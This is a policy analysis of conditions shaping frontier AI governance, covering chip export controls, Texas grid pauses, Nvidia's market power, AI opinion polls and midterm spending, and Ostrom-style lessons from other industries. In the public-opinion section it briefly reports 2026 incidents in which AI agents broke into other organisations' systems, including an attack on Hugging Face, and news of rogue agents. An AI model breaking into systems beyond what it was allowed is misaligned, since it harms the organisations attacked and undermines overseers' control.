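The November 2026 rule closed a gap that had appeared to let Chinese companies rent time in other countries on the best American chips, which they could not buy. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had grown to meet the demand. BIS now argues that its rules have prohibited such rentals since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) is openly sceptical of this claim, because the 2023 text did not mention rentals and many companies had assumed they were legal.

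Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores roughly 15,800, so the limit is about 760 such chips, far fewer than a frontier training run uses. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that most exports of these chips to Brazil and four South-East Asian countries will need licences, unless the buyer is American. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

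### Did the controls work?

The controls changed who could buy what. China had provided at least a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026), and the company took a $5.5 billion charge because of the April 2025 restrictions.

Chinese developers found other ways to get computing. According to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing would come from rented data centres overseas and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. If the forecast was right, the earlier controls had large gaps, and strict enforcement of the new rule could remove a large part of China's supply. The size of the loss depends on how many licences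 BIS grants and how much of that computing Chinese companies can replace with domestic chips.

A lag of four to eight months is small after four years of controls, but it does not show that the controls failed, because the lag might have been even smaller without them. To measure the controls' effect, researchers would need a good estimate of what Chinese developers could have built with unrestricted chips, which is hard to produce.

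The controls may also undermine themselves. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that US officials allowed H200 sales partly because the bans had pushed Chinese firms to develop their own chips, such as Huawei's Ascend series. China wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022, so the controls cannot explain all of this effort. But if they speed it up, Chinese dependence on American chips is a quasi-parameter, one that BIS can rely on this year but that shrinks with each year of restriction.

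An American licence was only one of the permissions a sale required. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* says that Nvidia had delivered none, because the buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that several internet companies later obtained about 10,000 chips each, while about 600,000 sat in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland.

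Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter to 25 October, then announced on 17 November that it was no longer shipping them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that Kress gave no reason. The week before the announcement, the board had removed Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive and the leading advocate of sales to China. It reinstated him on 23 November after President Trump took his side.

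In Ostrom's terms, the aggregation rule for these sales is unanimity, since Washington, Beijing and Nvidia can each block a sale. A Chinese developer must take all three decisions as given, but would be unwise to assume they will last. Trump suggested in November that Nvidia might sell China its more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

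China can restrict American supply in turn. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in semiconductors. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that on 24 November China extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium and two other minerals to the United States, but only until 27 January.

### Electricity in Texas

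A state governor can also delay the growth of computing. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas wrote to the Public Utility Commission, which regulates electricity in the state, and to ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid. He told them to audit every data centre seeking a grid connection and to connect no new ones until the audit was finished. The audit includes each project's finances, owners, and use of power and water, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026).

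ERCOT complied the same day. It postponed "Batch Zero", its first joint study of large new users, and stopped approving requests to switch on data centres of 75 megawatts or more. Companies had little warning. According to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), most applicants had just posted security of $50,000 per megawatt to join the study. At that rate, the security for a 500-megawatt site is $25 million.

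Large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, about five times Texas's record peak demand, and data centres accounted for roughly 90 per cent of the requests. Many of these projects will never be built, since a company can apply in several places and build in only one. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that in September ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, placed 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 302.2 gigawatts from Batch Zero. The queue is therefore better evidence of how many companies want the option of using Texan power than of how much they will use.

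In September Abbott also paused environmental permits for data centres, but that pause ended in mid-November. The grid pause appeared to still be in force on 28 November. ERCOT's reports on the audit are due on 10 December, and the commission plans to discuss them a week later.

Abbott's stated concerns were bills, water and grid reliability, and the order applies equally to cryptocurrency mines and ordinary cloud storage. But a frontier developer with an unconnected site must still wait, build its own power plant or go elsewhere. The pause therefore constrains a company's next data centre much more than its existing ones. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that the order may not cover sites with purely on-site power, or those in the roughly 50 Texan counties outside ERCOT's region.

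Governments can cut computing supply far faster than they can add to it. Abbott stopped new connections with a letter, but serving the queue would have required power stations and transmission lines that take much longer to build. BIS can likewise restrict the supply of chips far faster than it can increase it.

### Companies make the market too

For a small company, the behaviour of Nvidia or OpenAI is part of the market. For Nvidia and OpenAI, it is a choice.

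In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The platform hosts over three million AI models, and more than 200,000 companies use it to find, test and run them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the platform would keep supporting other companies' chips and that nobody would need Nvidia hardware to use it. Critics replied that Nvidia could keep this promise and still arrange for models to run fastest on its own chips. A rival chip designer has no say in how Nvidia runs the platform, though it could pay to support another one.

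After SpaceX bought the company behind Cursor, a popular programming tool, for $60 billion, OpenAI said it would withdraw its models from Cursor starting in November. It said it could not be sure that SpaceX, led by Elon Musk, would respect its contract. Cursor's customers had about two months to prepare for a change that a single supplier had decided to make. They could switch to other companies' models, which limited the harm, but a customer that had built its product around one model would have more to lose.

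Nvidia also influences how the chip shortage affects each developer. It has acknowledged giving priority to the customers it thinks will use the chips soonest (Kirkwood 2025, *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*), which sounds like a sensible way to ration them. A developer's supply therefore depends partly on Nvidia's opinion of it, and Nvidia is an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

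### What could competition authorities change, and when?

Competition authorities have the most power over a merger before it closes. Nvidia expects to complete the Hugging Face purchase in the first half of 2027. Before then, the US Justice Department could sue to block it or negotiate conditions, such as equal treatment for other companies' chips. The department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report based on two unnamed people. Nvidia gave up an earlier purchase, of the chip designer Arm, in February 2022, after regulators in several countries objected to the deal it had announced in September 2020.

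Changing how a dominant company behaves takes longer. The Justice Department subpoenaed Nvidia in 2024 over concerns that the company penalised customers who also bought from rivals. More than two years later, officials were still asking questions and had not sued. The department's case against Google over internet search took almost five years, from the lawsuit in October 2020 to the court's remedies decision in September 2025, and appeals can add more time. A developer planning its next three models can reasonably treat Nvidia's position as fixed, even if it expects the government to win eventually.

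Kirkwood lists inquiries into Nvidia in the United States, Britain, the EU, France, South Korea and China, and describes them as largely stalled. She argues that governments that want Nvidia's help to build national AI infrastructure have become less willing to confront the company. The slow pace fits her explanation but is not strong evidence for it, because competition cases are slow in most industries.

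Even a successful case would not produce more chips in the short run. A court could forbid exclusive contracts, which would help AMD and others find customers, but those companies would still need factory capacity and memory.

### Is a concentrated industry easier to govern?

A regulator with fifty expert staff can examine five frontier developers much more thoroughly than five hundred. A small group of companies can also agree on common tests more easily than a large one, and the White House accord needed only six. Export controls depend on concentration too. If fifty companies in twenty countries made chips as good as Nvidia's, an American licence requirement would achieve little.

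The opposing argument is that a government comes to depend on the companies it is supposed to control. It buys their products and needs their investment, which adds to the risk of regulatory capture. Kim (2026), in *Nobody's Blueprint*, adds that governments can no longer see where the technology is heading. American agencies funded the early internet and helped to design it, so they understood its foundations. Private companies, by contrast, produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable AI models released in 2024.

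Kim's objection is really to private ownership, so it would apply equally to a hundred private developers. A duty to disclose would show officials what the largest companies were building, which breaking them up would not, and the duty is easier to enforce on a few companies. Kirkwood's concern about dependence is harder to answer, because a government that needs a particular supplier may hesitate to use its powers.

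Nvidia's recent history suggests that market concentration can both help and hinder regulators. BIS could cut off most of China's legal supply of AI chips because so much of it came from one American company. But Nvidia's chief executive then spent months lobbying the president to relax the controls, and the president did. Concentration seems to help most when officials have their own information and other suppliers, and much less when they rely on the company for both.

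The times in the table are rough judgments, drawn mostly from the cases above.

| Condition | Who can move it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of frontier developers | Investors and new companies; competition authorities, by blocking mergers | Years to build a rival; one to two years for a contested merger |
| Capital spending | Each company's executives and board; its investors | Months for projects not yet begun; much longer once building starts |
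| Computing contracts | The developer and its supplier together | At signing for new contracts; otherwise by renegotiation or when they expire |
| World supply of chips and memory | Manufacturers, sometimes with public subsidy | Several years for a new factory |
| China's access to American chips | BIS, the Chinese government and Nvidia, each of which can stop sales | A day to restrict; months or more to restore |
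| Grid connections in Texas | The governor, the utility commission and ERCOT; the state legislature | A day to pause; nearly four months without a restart by late November; years to add power |
| Lag of open-weight models | Developers that publish weights; governments that restrict publication or chips | Immediate for the next model; impossible for weights already published |
| Access to a particular model or platform | Its owner, within its contracts | About two months in Cursor's case |
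| Nvidia's treatment of customers | Nvidia; competition authorities and courts | At once if Nvidia chooses; probably five years or more through the courts |

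## Is public opinion a fixed condition?

"Public opinion" can mean what people want, how much they care about it compared with other issues (its salience), or whether it affects votes and laws. These can change at different speeds. Developers and legislatures may still be tempted to treat public opinion as fixed, because a developer can't buy public approval the way it buys chips, and a legislature can't change what people think by passing a law.

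A politician can lose votes by backing a popular law. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a progressive polling project, reports that 66 per cent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12 per cent wanted less. Suppose a senator backed a new law, and 2 per cent of the first group switched their vote to her while 12 per cent of the second group switched against her. She would gain 1.3 points and lose 1.4, so she would do better to oppose the law. If an accident doubled the share of regulation's supporters willing to switch, she would gain 2.6 points and do better to back it, even though nobody had changed their mind about regulation.

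### What people say they want

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys that recruited people at random, and in each, more people were negative about AI than positive. The table includes two of these surveys, along with polls on regulation and one from Britain. The other polls come from The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* and YouGov.

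| Pollster and date | Sample | Question, in short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 US adults | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% both equally |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 17–20 September 2026 | 1,277 US adults | Would it be good or bad to slow AI development? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 30 September–5 October 2026 | 3,526 registered US voters | Do you support stricter government regulation of AI? | Yes: 80% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans |
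| Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post, 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 US adults | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% bad, 42% good |
| YouGov, December 2025 | 1,287 UK adults | Are you concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity? | 75% concerned, 20% not |

Wording strongly affects the size of these majorities. Only 9 per cent chose the positive answer in the Pew survey, where many took the middle option. In the Ipsos survey, where nearly everyone picked a side, 42 per cent called AI good for society.

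Answers about the worst outcomes vary too. In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" and 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned. A month later, 33 per cent told Ipsos that AI posed a "high risk" of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely but worth worrying about could truthfully say they are concerned without calling the risk high.

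Polls on competition with China can seem contradictory for the same reason. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, reports that most Americans want the country to develop AI faster than China but also want to slow AI down. When Reuters/Ipsos made people choose that same week, 73 per cent prioritised safe and responsible development and 23 per cent prioritised staying ahead. A politician could use these polls to defend either a race or a slowdown.

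People in Britain worry about jobs as well as catastrophe. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic effects, and six in ten expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. So far, this widespread worry has not been enough to produce a British statute on frontier models.

### How much they care

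Navigator Research found that more Americans than before wanted the president and Congress to make AI a priority, but that it still ranked below inflation and the economy. Exit polls from the November 2026 midterm elections suggest that AI may have become more important to voters. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites exit polling in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision.

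The exit poll probably overstates how many votes AI changed. A voter can call several issues a major factor, and most who named AI may have supported the same party anyway. The question also combined AI with data centres, which affect people's electricity bills and neighbourhoods whether or not they worry about frontier models. A developer should not assume that a voter who opposes a local data centre also wants limits on training.

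### What moves opinion?

Opinion usually moves slowly. When Pew first asked its question in November 2021, with a slightly different introduction, 37 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited. That share rose to 52 per cent by June 2026, an average of about 3 points a year. This is about a quarter of a point a month, far too little for an ordinary poll to detect.

The average combines age groups whose views have changed differently. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that concern among people aged 30 and over rose mainly in the first two years, a period that includes the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Concern among adults under 30 has kept rising. The share of this younger group who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 per cent between 2024 and 2026, so worries about work may explain part of the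 increase.

Politics also affects public opinion. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 per cent of American liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI could end humanity. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61 per cent among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44 per cent. This suggests that frightening news did not affect both groups equally. One possible explanation is that people take cues from politicians they trust, and a Republican president was dismissing the warnings.

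The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed from July 2026, in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, offer a possible test. Pollsters asked these questions both before and after July:

| Question | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could AI get out of control and put humanity's future at risk? (Reuters/Ipsos) | About 62%, August 2025 | 62%, October 2026 | Roughly none |
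| Should the government refrain from using AI to choose targets for military strikes? (Reuters/Ipsos) | 49%, August 2025 | 57%, October 2026 | +8 points |
| Do you want more regulation of AI? (Navigator Research) | 60%, December 2025 | 66%, October 2026 | +6 points |

These polls were taken ten months or more apart, and much else happened in between, including the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, so they cannot isolate the effect of the incidents. In a question Reuters/Ipsos asked more often, the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 per cent in August 2026 to 39 per cent in September. But the August poll came after the first disclosures, so it doesn't show what people thought before them, and two samples of about 1,300 people can differ by nearly 4 points by chance.

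A poll that asked the same question in early July and early August would be much better evidence, but none of these did. The results are still evidence against a large, immediate jump in the fear of losing control, which was about as common after the incidents as a year earlier.

### When an accident leads to a law

An accident can affect politics without changing many people's preferences. *After Disaster* (1997), by the political scientist Thomas Birkland, calls certain accidents and disasters "focusing events", which are sudden and fairly rare. They harm a particular place or group, or show that greater harm is possible, and the public and policymakers learn of them at almost the same time.

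Such an event puts an issue on the agenda, the short list of problems that officials are actively considering. It gives people who already wanted change a new argument, while those who benefit from the existing rules try to present the event as minor or unusual. A law is more likely to follow if the harm is visible, an organised group is ready to use the event, and someone has a workable proposal. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act within 17 months. Legislators had argued over similar bills for more than a decade, so they could draw on earlier proposals.

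The July attack on Hugging Face only partly fits this definition. It was sudden and showed that worse was possible, but it caused little economic damage and left no pictures comparable to those of oil-covered birds. OpenAI's engineers had also seen early signs two months before the public heard about the attack.

By early December Congress had passed no frontier AI law. Some of the conditions for one were present, namely a draft bill from June by Obernolte and Trahan and well-funded groups in favour of regulation. But the dispute over preemption continued. An agency with suitable powers can act sooner. Italy's data protection authority used an existing privacy law to restrict ChatGPT about 120 days after the chatbot's launch.

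### Does news coverage produce regulation?

An analysis posted on LessWrong examined whether regulation of AI and nuclear energy follows the news. It combined a database of news articles from around the world, Google search data, and a hand-made list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025.

AI regulatory events averaged 0.15 per month before ChatGPT's launch and 1.00 per month after it. The period after the launch also had the most positive sustained news coverage of AI and the largest rise in searches. This counts against the idea that only alarming news leads to regulation.

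The writer then looked at which series helped to predict the others:

- Once the analysis took search interest into account, the amount of news coverage did not help to predict regulation.
- Search interest predicted more positive coverage. The p-value was 0.006, which means that if the two were unrelated, chance would produce a link this strong about 6 times in 1,000.
- Positive coverage did not predict search interest (p = 0.905).
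- Tests of whether public attention predicts regulation were inconclusive.

These correlations do not show that public attention causes regulation. ChatGPT's launch could have separately prompted people to search, journalists to write and officials to act, so all three series could have risen together even if none affected the others. Some of the later events also originated before the launch, such as the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed 19 months earlier, in April 2021. The list also counts a minor rule and a major statute as one event each, and people may search for a product without wanting a law about it.

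The drafting history of the AI Act is better evidence of a cause. The original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and negotiators added a chapter on them after ChatGPT became popular. ChatGPT therefore seems to have changed the law, but the negotiators could have learned about it by using it themselves, so public opinion may not have been the reason they acted.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

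Two rival networks of political committees tried to influence American AI policy through the midterms. Leading the Future, whose funders include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Public First, which has received money from Anthropic, wants stricter rules. Both networks include super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates.

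| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41, with two races still uncalled | 10 |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates held safe seats. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports an analysis by the news site The Intercept, which found that only 5 per cent of AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. A committee that backs an almost certain winner does not change the result, though it may gain a grateful member of Congress.

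The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost in June despite the larger spending on his side, though he might have done worse without it. He later said that the spending had "served to elevate the issue of AI". If he is right, an expensive campaign against a supporter of regulation can raise the salience of AI even when the candidate loses.

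Leading the Future's network also lost in South Carolina, where two of its committees spent $4.8m on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. President Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024.

*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) presents the election results as a warning to politicians who side with the AI industry. Several Democrats won after campaigning against data centres. But Democrats won in many places for many reasons, and winners like to credit the issues they campaigned on. To estimate the effect of AI industry money, researchers would need to compare similar races with and without it, which is difficult because committees don't choose races at random.

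The elections may still affect policy through the people who won. The new members of the House include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who helped write state AI laws in California and Colorado. They will bring proposals with them, and an accident is more likely to lead to a law when a proposal is ready.

### Warnings from inside the industry

Companies and their staff also try to shape opinion directly. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the danger that AI could wipe out humanity. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10 per cent. That month, Dario Amodei also published his call to pace the frontier, and an open letter with a similar aim circulated.

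These warnings reached a large audience. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The warnings' effect on opinion is less clear, because the resignation, the essay and the continuing news about rogue agents came within weeks of each other. A warning may be more believable when someone gives up a job to make it, but none of these polls tested that.

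The industry also sends conflicting messages. Leading the Future promotes AI as a source of American leadership, while some AI executives call for restraint. Neither message has made people trust the companies. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent of Americans said AI firms had not done enough to prevent serious harm. People who distrust a company may believe its warnings about AI and still doubt that it should write the rules.

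### Do politicians follow opinion?

President Trump rejected AI guardrails in September 2026, although most voters in his party supported stricter regulation. His decision is hard to reconcile with the claim that politicians do what voters want. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that 67 per cent of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI.

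He faced less pressure for several reasons. The Constitution bars him from another term, so voters could punish only his party. His supporters were also less worried than other Americans. In the October Ipsos poll, 51 per cent of Republicans called AI good for society. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 29 per cent of Republicans thought AI's risks were very serious, compared with 53 per cent of Democrats. Large donors from the technology industry also favoured his party.

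About two weeks later, Trump and six companies signed the voluntary White House accord. Trump may have felt some pressure from voters, but not enough to accept a binding law. Equally, the companies may have wanted a substitute for such a law.

Other politicians seem more responsive. Governor Abbott of Texas paused new data-centre connections three months before he stood for re-election, although he cited bills, water and the electricity grid as his reasons. He lost to a Democrat who had campaigned on unease about data centres. His case suggests that a politician may respond to public concern and still not win back concerned voters.

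The claim is more plausible in a narrower form: politicians respond when enough voters care about an issue to punish them, and when those voters can affect their careers. Even then, institutions determine how they can respond. The Democrats who take control of Congress in January can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's agreement, but they would need two thirds of the votes in each chamber to pass a law over his veto.

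### For whom is opinion a given?

Whether public opinion is a fixed condition depends on who is acting and over what period. The entries below are judgments based on the evidence above, and the ten-year entries are the least certain.

| Who | One month | One year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer | Given, unless it causes or discloses a serious accident | Mostly given; it can avoid accidents and publish evidence | Partly a lever, through its safety record and its products' effects |
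| A regulator | Given | Mostly given; its findings can draw attention to a risk | Partly a lever, since people may come to trust or distrust its work |
| A campaign group | Preferences are given; attention is partly a lever after an event | Attention and a few elections are partly levers | Partly a lever, though parties, the economy and AI itself may matter more |

A developer can damage public opinion more than it can improve it. People often judge the industry as a whole, so a careful company shares the benefit of the trust it earns with its rivals, and can lose some of that trust when a rival has an accident. Trust in the industry therefore resembles a public good, and each company has too little incentive to build it.

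Over a decade, public opinion is a quasi-parameter, because the behaviour of developers and governments slowly changes it. A developer can reasonably rely on the latest polls when planning a release for next month, but it takes a much larger risk if it signs a ten-year data-centre contract on the assumption that opinion won't change.

A regulator should be more cautious than a campaign group about trying to change public opinion. Its legal duties remain when the public loses interest, and if it appears to campaign, it may lose the trust it needs to investigate fairly. It can still publish its findings and let others argue about them.

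A campaign group's most useful work in an ordinary month may be to draft a bill, find sponsors and work out which committee would consider it, so that legislators have something to vote on if public attention suddenly rises. A typical month of advertising is unlikely to change many minds, and the group cannot control when an accident will draw attention to the issue.

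## What has institutional analysis found in other technologies, and does it carry over?

Researchers have used Ostrom's framework to study open-source software, connected devices and medical AI. Most of this work records which rules exist and does not test whether they change behaviour. Better evidence of whether rules change behaviour comes from studies of two American industries, nuclear power and chemicals, that tried to police themselves after a disaster. The nuclear scheme seems to have worked, but researchers found no sign that the chemical one did. An analyst can check whether the conditions that differed between the two schemes exist in frontier AI.

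### Rules in open-source software

Open-source projects publish their code so that anyone may use and change it. Copying does not use the code up, so the main danger is that contributors stop working on it. Charles Schweik and Robert English studied this in *Internet Success* (2012), using an approach that Ostrom and her colleagues had developed for natural resources. They classified more than 100,000 projects on the hosting site SourceForge as successful or abandoned, and surveyed developers. An established project counted as a success if it had made at least three useful releases. Projects that had not yet released anything were more likely to succeed if they had clear goals and hard-working leaders. Most projects were small and had few formal rules, so the study tells us more about leadership than about how to design rules.

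Large projects write down more of their rules. *From Collaboration to Regulation* (Qiu, Yang and Zhou, 2026) examines PyTorch, TensorFlow and Paddle, three software frameworks for building deep-learning models. It sorts the rules in 109 documents, dating up to the end of 2024, into Ostrom's seven types and traces their history through more than 1,700 recorded changes. PyTorch, for example, encourages reviewers to respond to proposed code within 24 hours. Paddle has a boundary rule requiring candidates for "committer" to have made high-quality contributions and to be recommended by existing committers.

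Rules for daily work, such as how to submit code, generally appeared earlier and changed more often than rules about roles and how people obtain them. This fits Ostrom's view that deeper rules are harder to change, though a written rule may also stay the same because everyone ignores it. The three projects had similar rules for daily work but differed more in their hierarchies and rewards. Because all three are large and active, the study has no failed projects for comparison and cannot show that any of these rules helped them succeed.

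Many projects begin with a founder who decides everything. Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source*, compared the first and latest governance files of 637 projects. Using the grammar of institutions, they extracted the roles in each file, the actions it covers, and words such as "must" and "may". They measured how evenly a file spreads its attention with entropy,

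*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of mentions that go to category *i*. If a file mentions only the maintainer, *H* is 0. If half the mentions go to the maintainer and half to an elected committee, *H* is 1. Over time the files covered more roles and actions, and covered them more evenly. But a founder can write a long governance file and keep all the power, and the sample includes only projects that wrote one.

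Open-source contributors who dislike a founder's decision can copy the code and start a rival project, which gives the founder a reason to listen to them. Staff at a frontier developer lack this advantage because they cannot take the model's weights with them if they resign.

### Devices, doctors and Claude's constitution

A smart light bulb is a private good, but its poor security can harm strangers. In the 2016 Mirai attack, criminals hijacked household devices and used them together to crash internet services. In *Governing the Internet of Everything*, Shackelford applies Ostrom's framework, and a later version of it for shared knowledge, to such devices. The chapter is conceptual and adds no new data. He places courts that define "reasonable care" at the constitutional level, policymakers at the collective-choice level, and companies and households at the operational level.

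Shackelford recommends polycentric governance but acknowledges its weaknesses. The framework is hard to apply to billions of devices because it has worked best on smaller groups. Its criteria for judging outcomes are underdeveloped, and it gives little guidance on which goals to pursue. Having many centres can also cause gridlock. He cites the Ostroms' own research on policing in Indianapolis, where medium-sized departments did better than both smaller and larger ones. Anyone who argues for spreading authority over AI therefore has to specify how widely to spread it.

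*'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023) used the seven rule types to examine how AI might affect the supervision of medical decisions in England and Wales. It found that hospitals rely on whole teams for this supervision. Senior doctors question junior ones, specialists meet to agree on treatment, and professional bodies and courts set standards for all of them. Policymakers, by contrast, often rely on a "human in the loop", a person who can intervene when a system makes a mistake.

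Morgan and colleagues identify several ways in which AI could weaken this arrangement. If software takes over routine tasks, junior doctors may not learn to judge when it is wrong. Senior doctors have professional reasons to train a junior colleague but fewer to correct a program. Data specialists who could question the system rarely hold senior positions. These are hypotheses drawn mainly from published literature, and Morgan and colleagues call for fieldwork to test them. The hypotheses also raise a question about frontier developers. If one executive approves each release, who has the knowledge and standing to challenge the test results beforehand?

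Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a written "constitution", a set of principles for how they should behave. In an abstract for IASC's *AI and environmental governance* (2025), a panel at a conference of commons researchers, Brent Never proposes to analyse this process using the three levels of rules. He outlines the approach but reports no results. The name "constitution" could mislead an analyst, because many of the document's provisions would be operational rules in Ostrom's sense, not constitutional ones. For example, a provision that Claude should refuse a certain request governs daily conduct, while a rule about who at Anthropic may amend that provision is a collective-choice rule.

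It is also unclear whether such a provision is still a rule once training has built it into a model. People can understand a rule and decide to break it, whereas training changes what a model tends to do, which in some ways is more like a physical condition than an instruction. *Never* also considers future systems whose rules people no longer write. If one model drafted the principles for the next, the analyst would have to decide whether to list the drafting model as a participant.

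### Which of Ostrom's principles suit a risky technology?

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom proposed eight design principles for managing shared resources. Berge and van Laerhoven (2011) explain that she derived them by comparing existing case studies, mainly of irrigation, forestry, fishing and herding, and that she judged success by how long the resource system had survived.

Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, concluded that the principles apply to a considerable extent to global resources and the risks of emerging technologies, but need some changes. Fishers on a lake can usually see who is taking too much, and they suffer if the fish disappear. But a new technology may endanger millions of people who have no part in developing it, and the damage may be hard to see until it is too late to learn from mistakes.

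| Ostrom's principle | Stern's approach | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Gives it much less weight | Risks cross borders and affect people who do not use the technology |
| People affected by the rules can help change them | Keeps it, and gives them a part in deciding what scientists should study | Experts alone cannot decide which risks matter |
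| Monitors answer to the users | Keeps monitoring, but makes monitors independent and answerable to everyone affected | Those who create a risk may not be those who bear it |
| Small organisations sit within larger ones | Keeps it, and links different kinds of institution from local to global | No single body can set and enforce all the rules |
| Rules fit local conditions | Adds investment in science and plans for changing the rules | Experience gives less guidance about a new technology |

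Stern's principles are less well tested than Ostrom's, because she could study villages that had managed their water for centuries, and no regime for an emerging technology has lasted that long. His principles are still useful for judging newer arrangements. The White House accord, for instance, falls well short on monitoring, because its outside auditors answer to the companies that hire them rather than to everyone affected.

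### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise safety standards across the industry. Joseph Rees told INPO's history in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' fear that another accident at any plant could close all the plants.

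INPO sent teams of experts, including staff from other operators, to inspect and grade each plant. The teams reported to the plant's chief executive, and INPO privately shared the grades with other chief executives. A poor grade was embarrassing and could raise a company's insurance costs. The industry's mutual insurer required its members to belong to INPO, so expulsion would have been expensive.

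The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stood behind INPO and could close a plant. For years, INPO criticised the managers of Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner a severe letter about its management, and the company's top executives soon left. Pressure from other operators seems to have worked much better once the regulator had acted.

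Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell sharply during the 1980s, so the plants were running more reliably. Rees's history gives good evidence of how the scheme influenced managers, but it cannot show how much of the improvement was due to INPO. The NRC also imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island, and Rees had no comparison group of American operators outside INPO.

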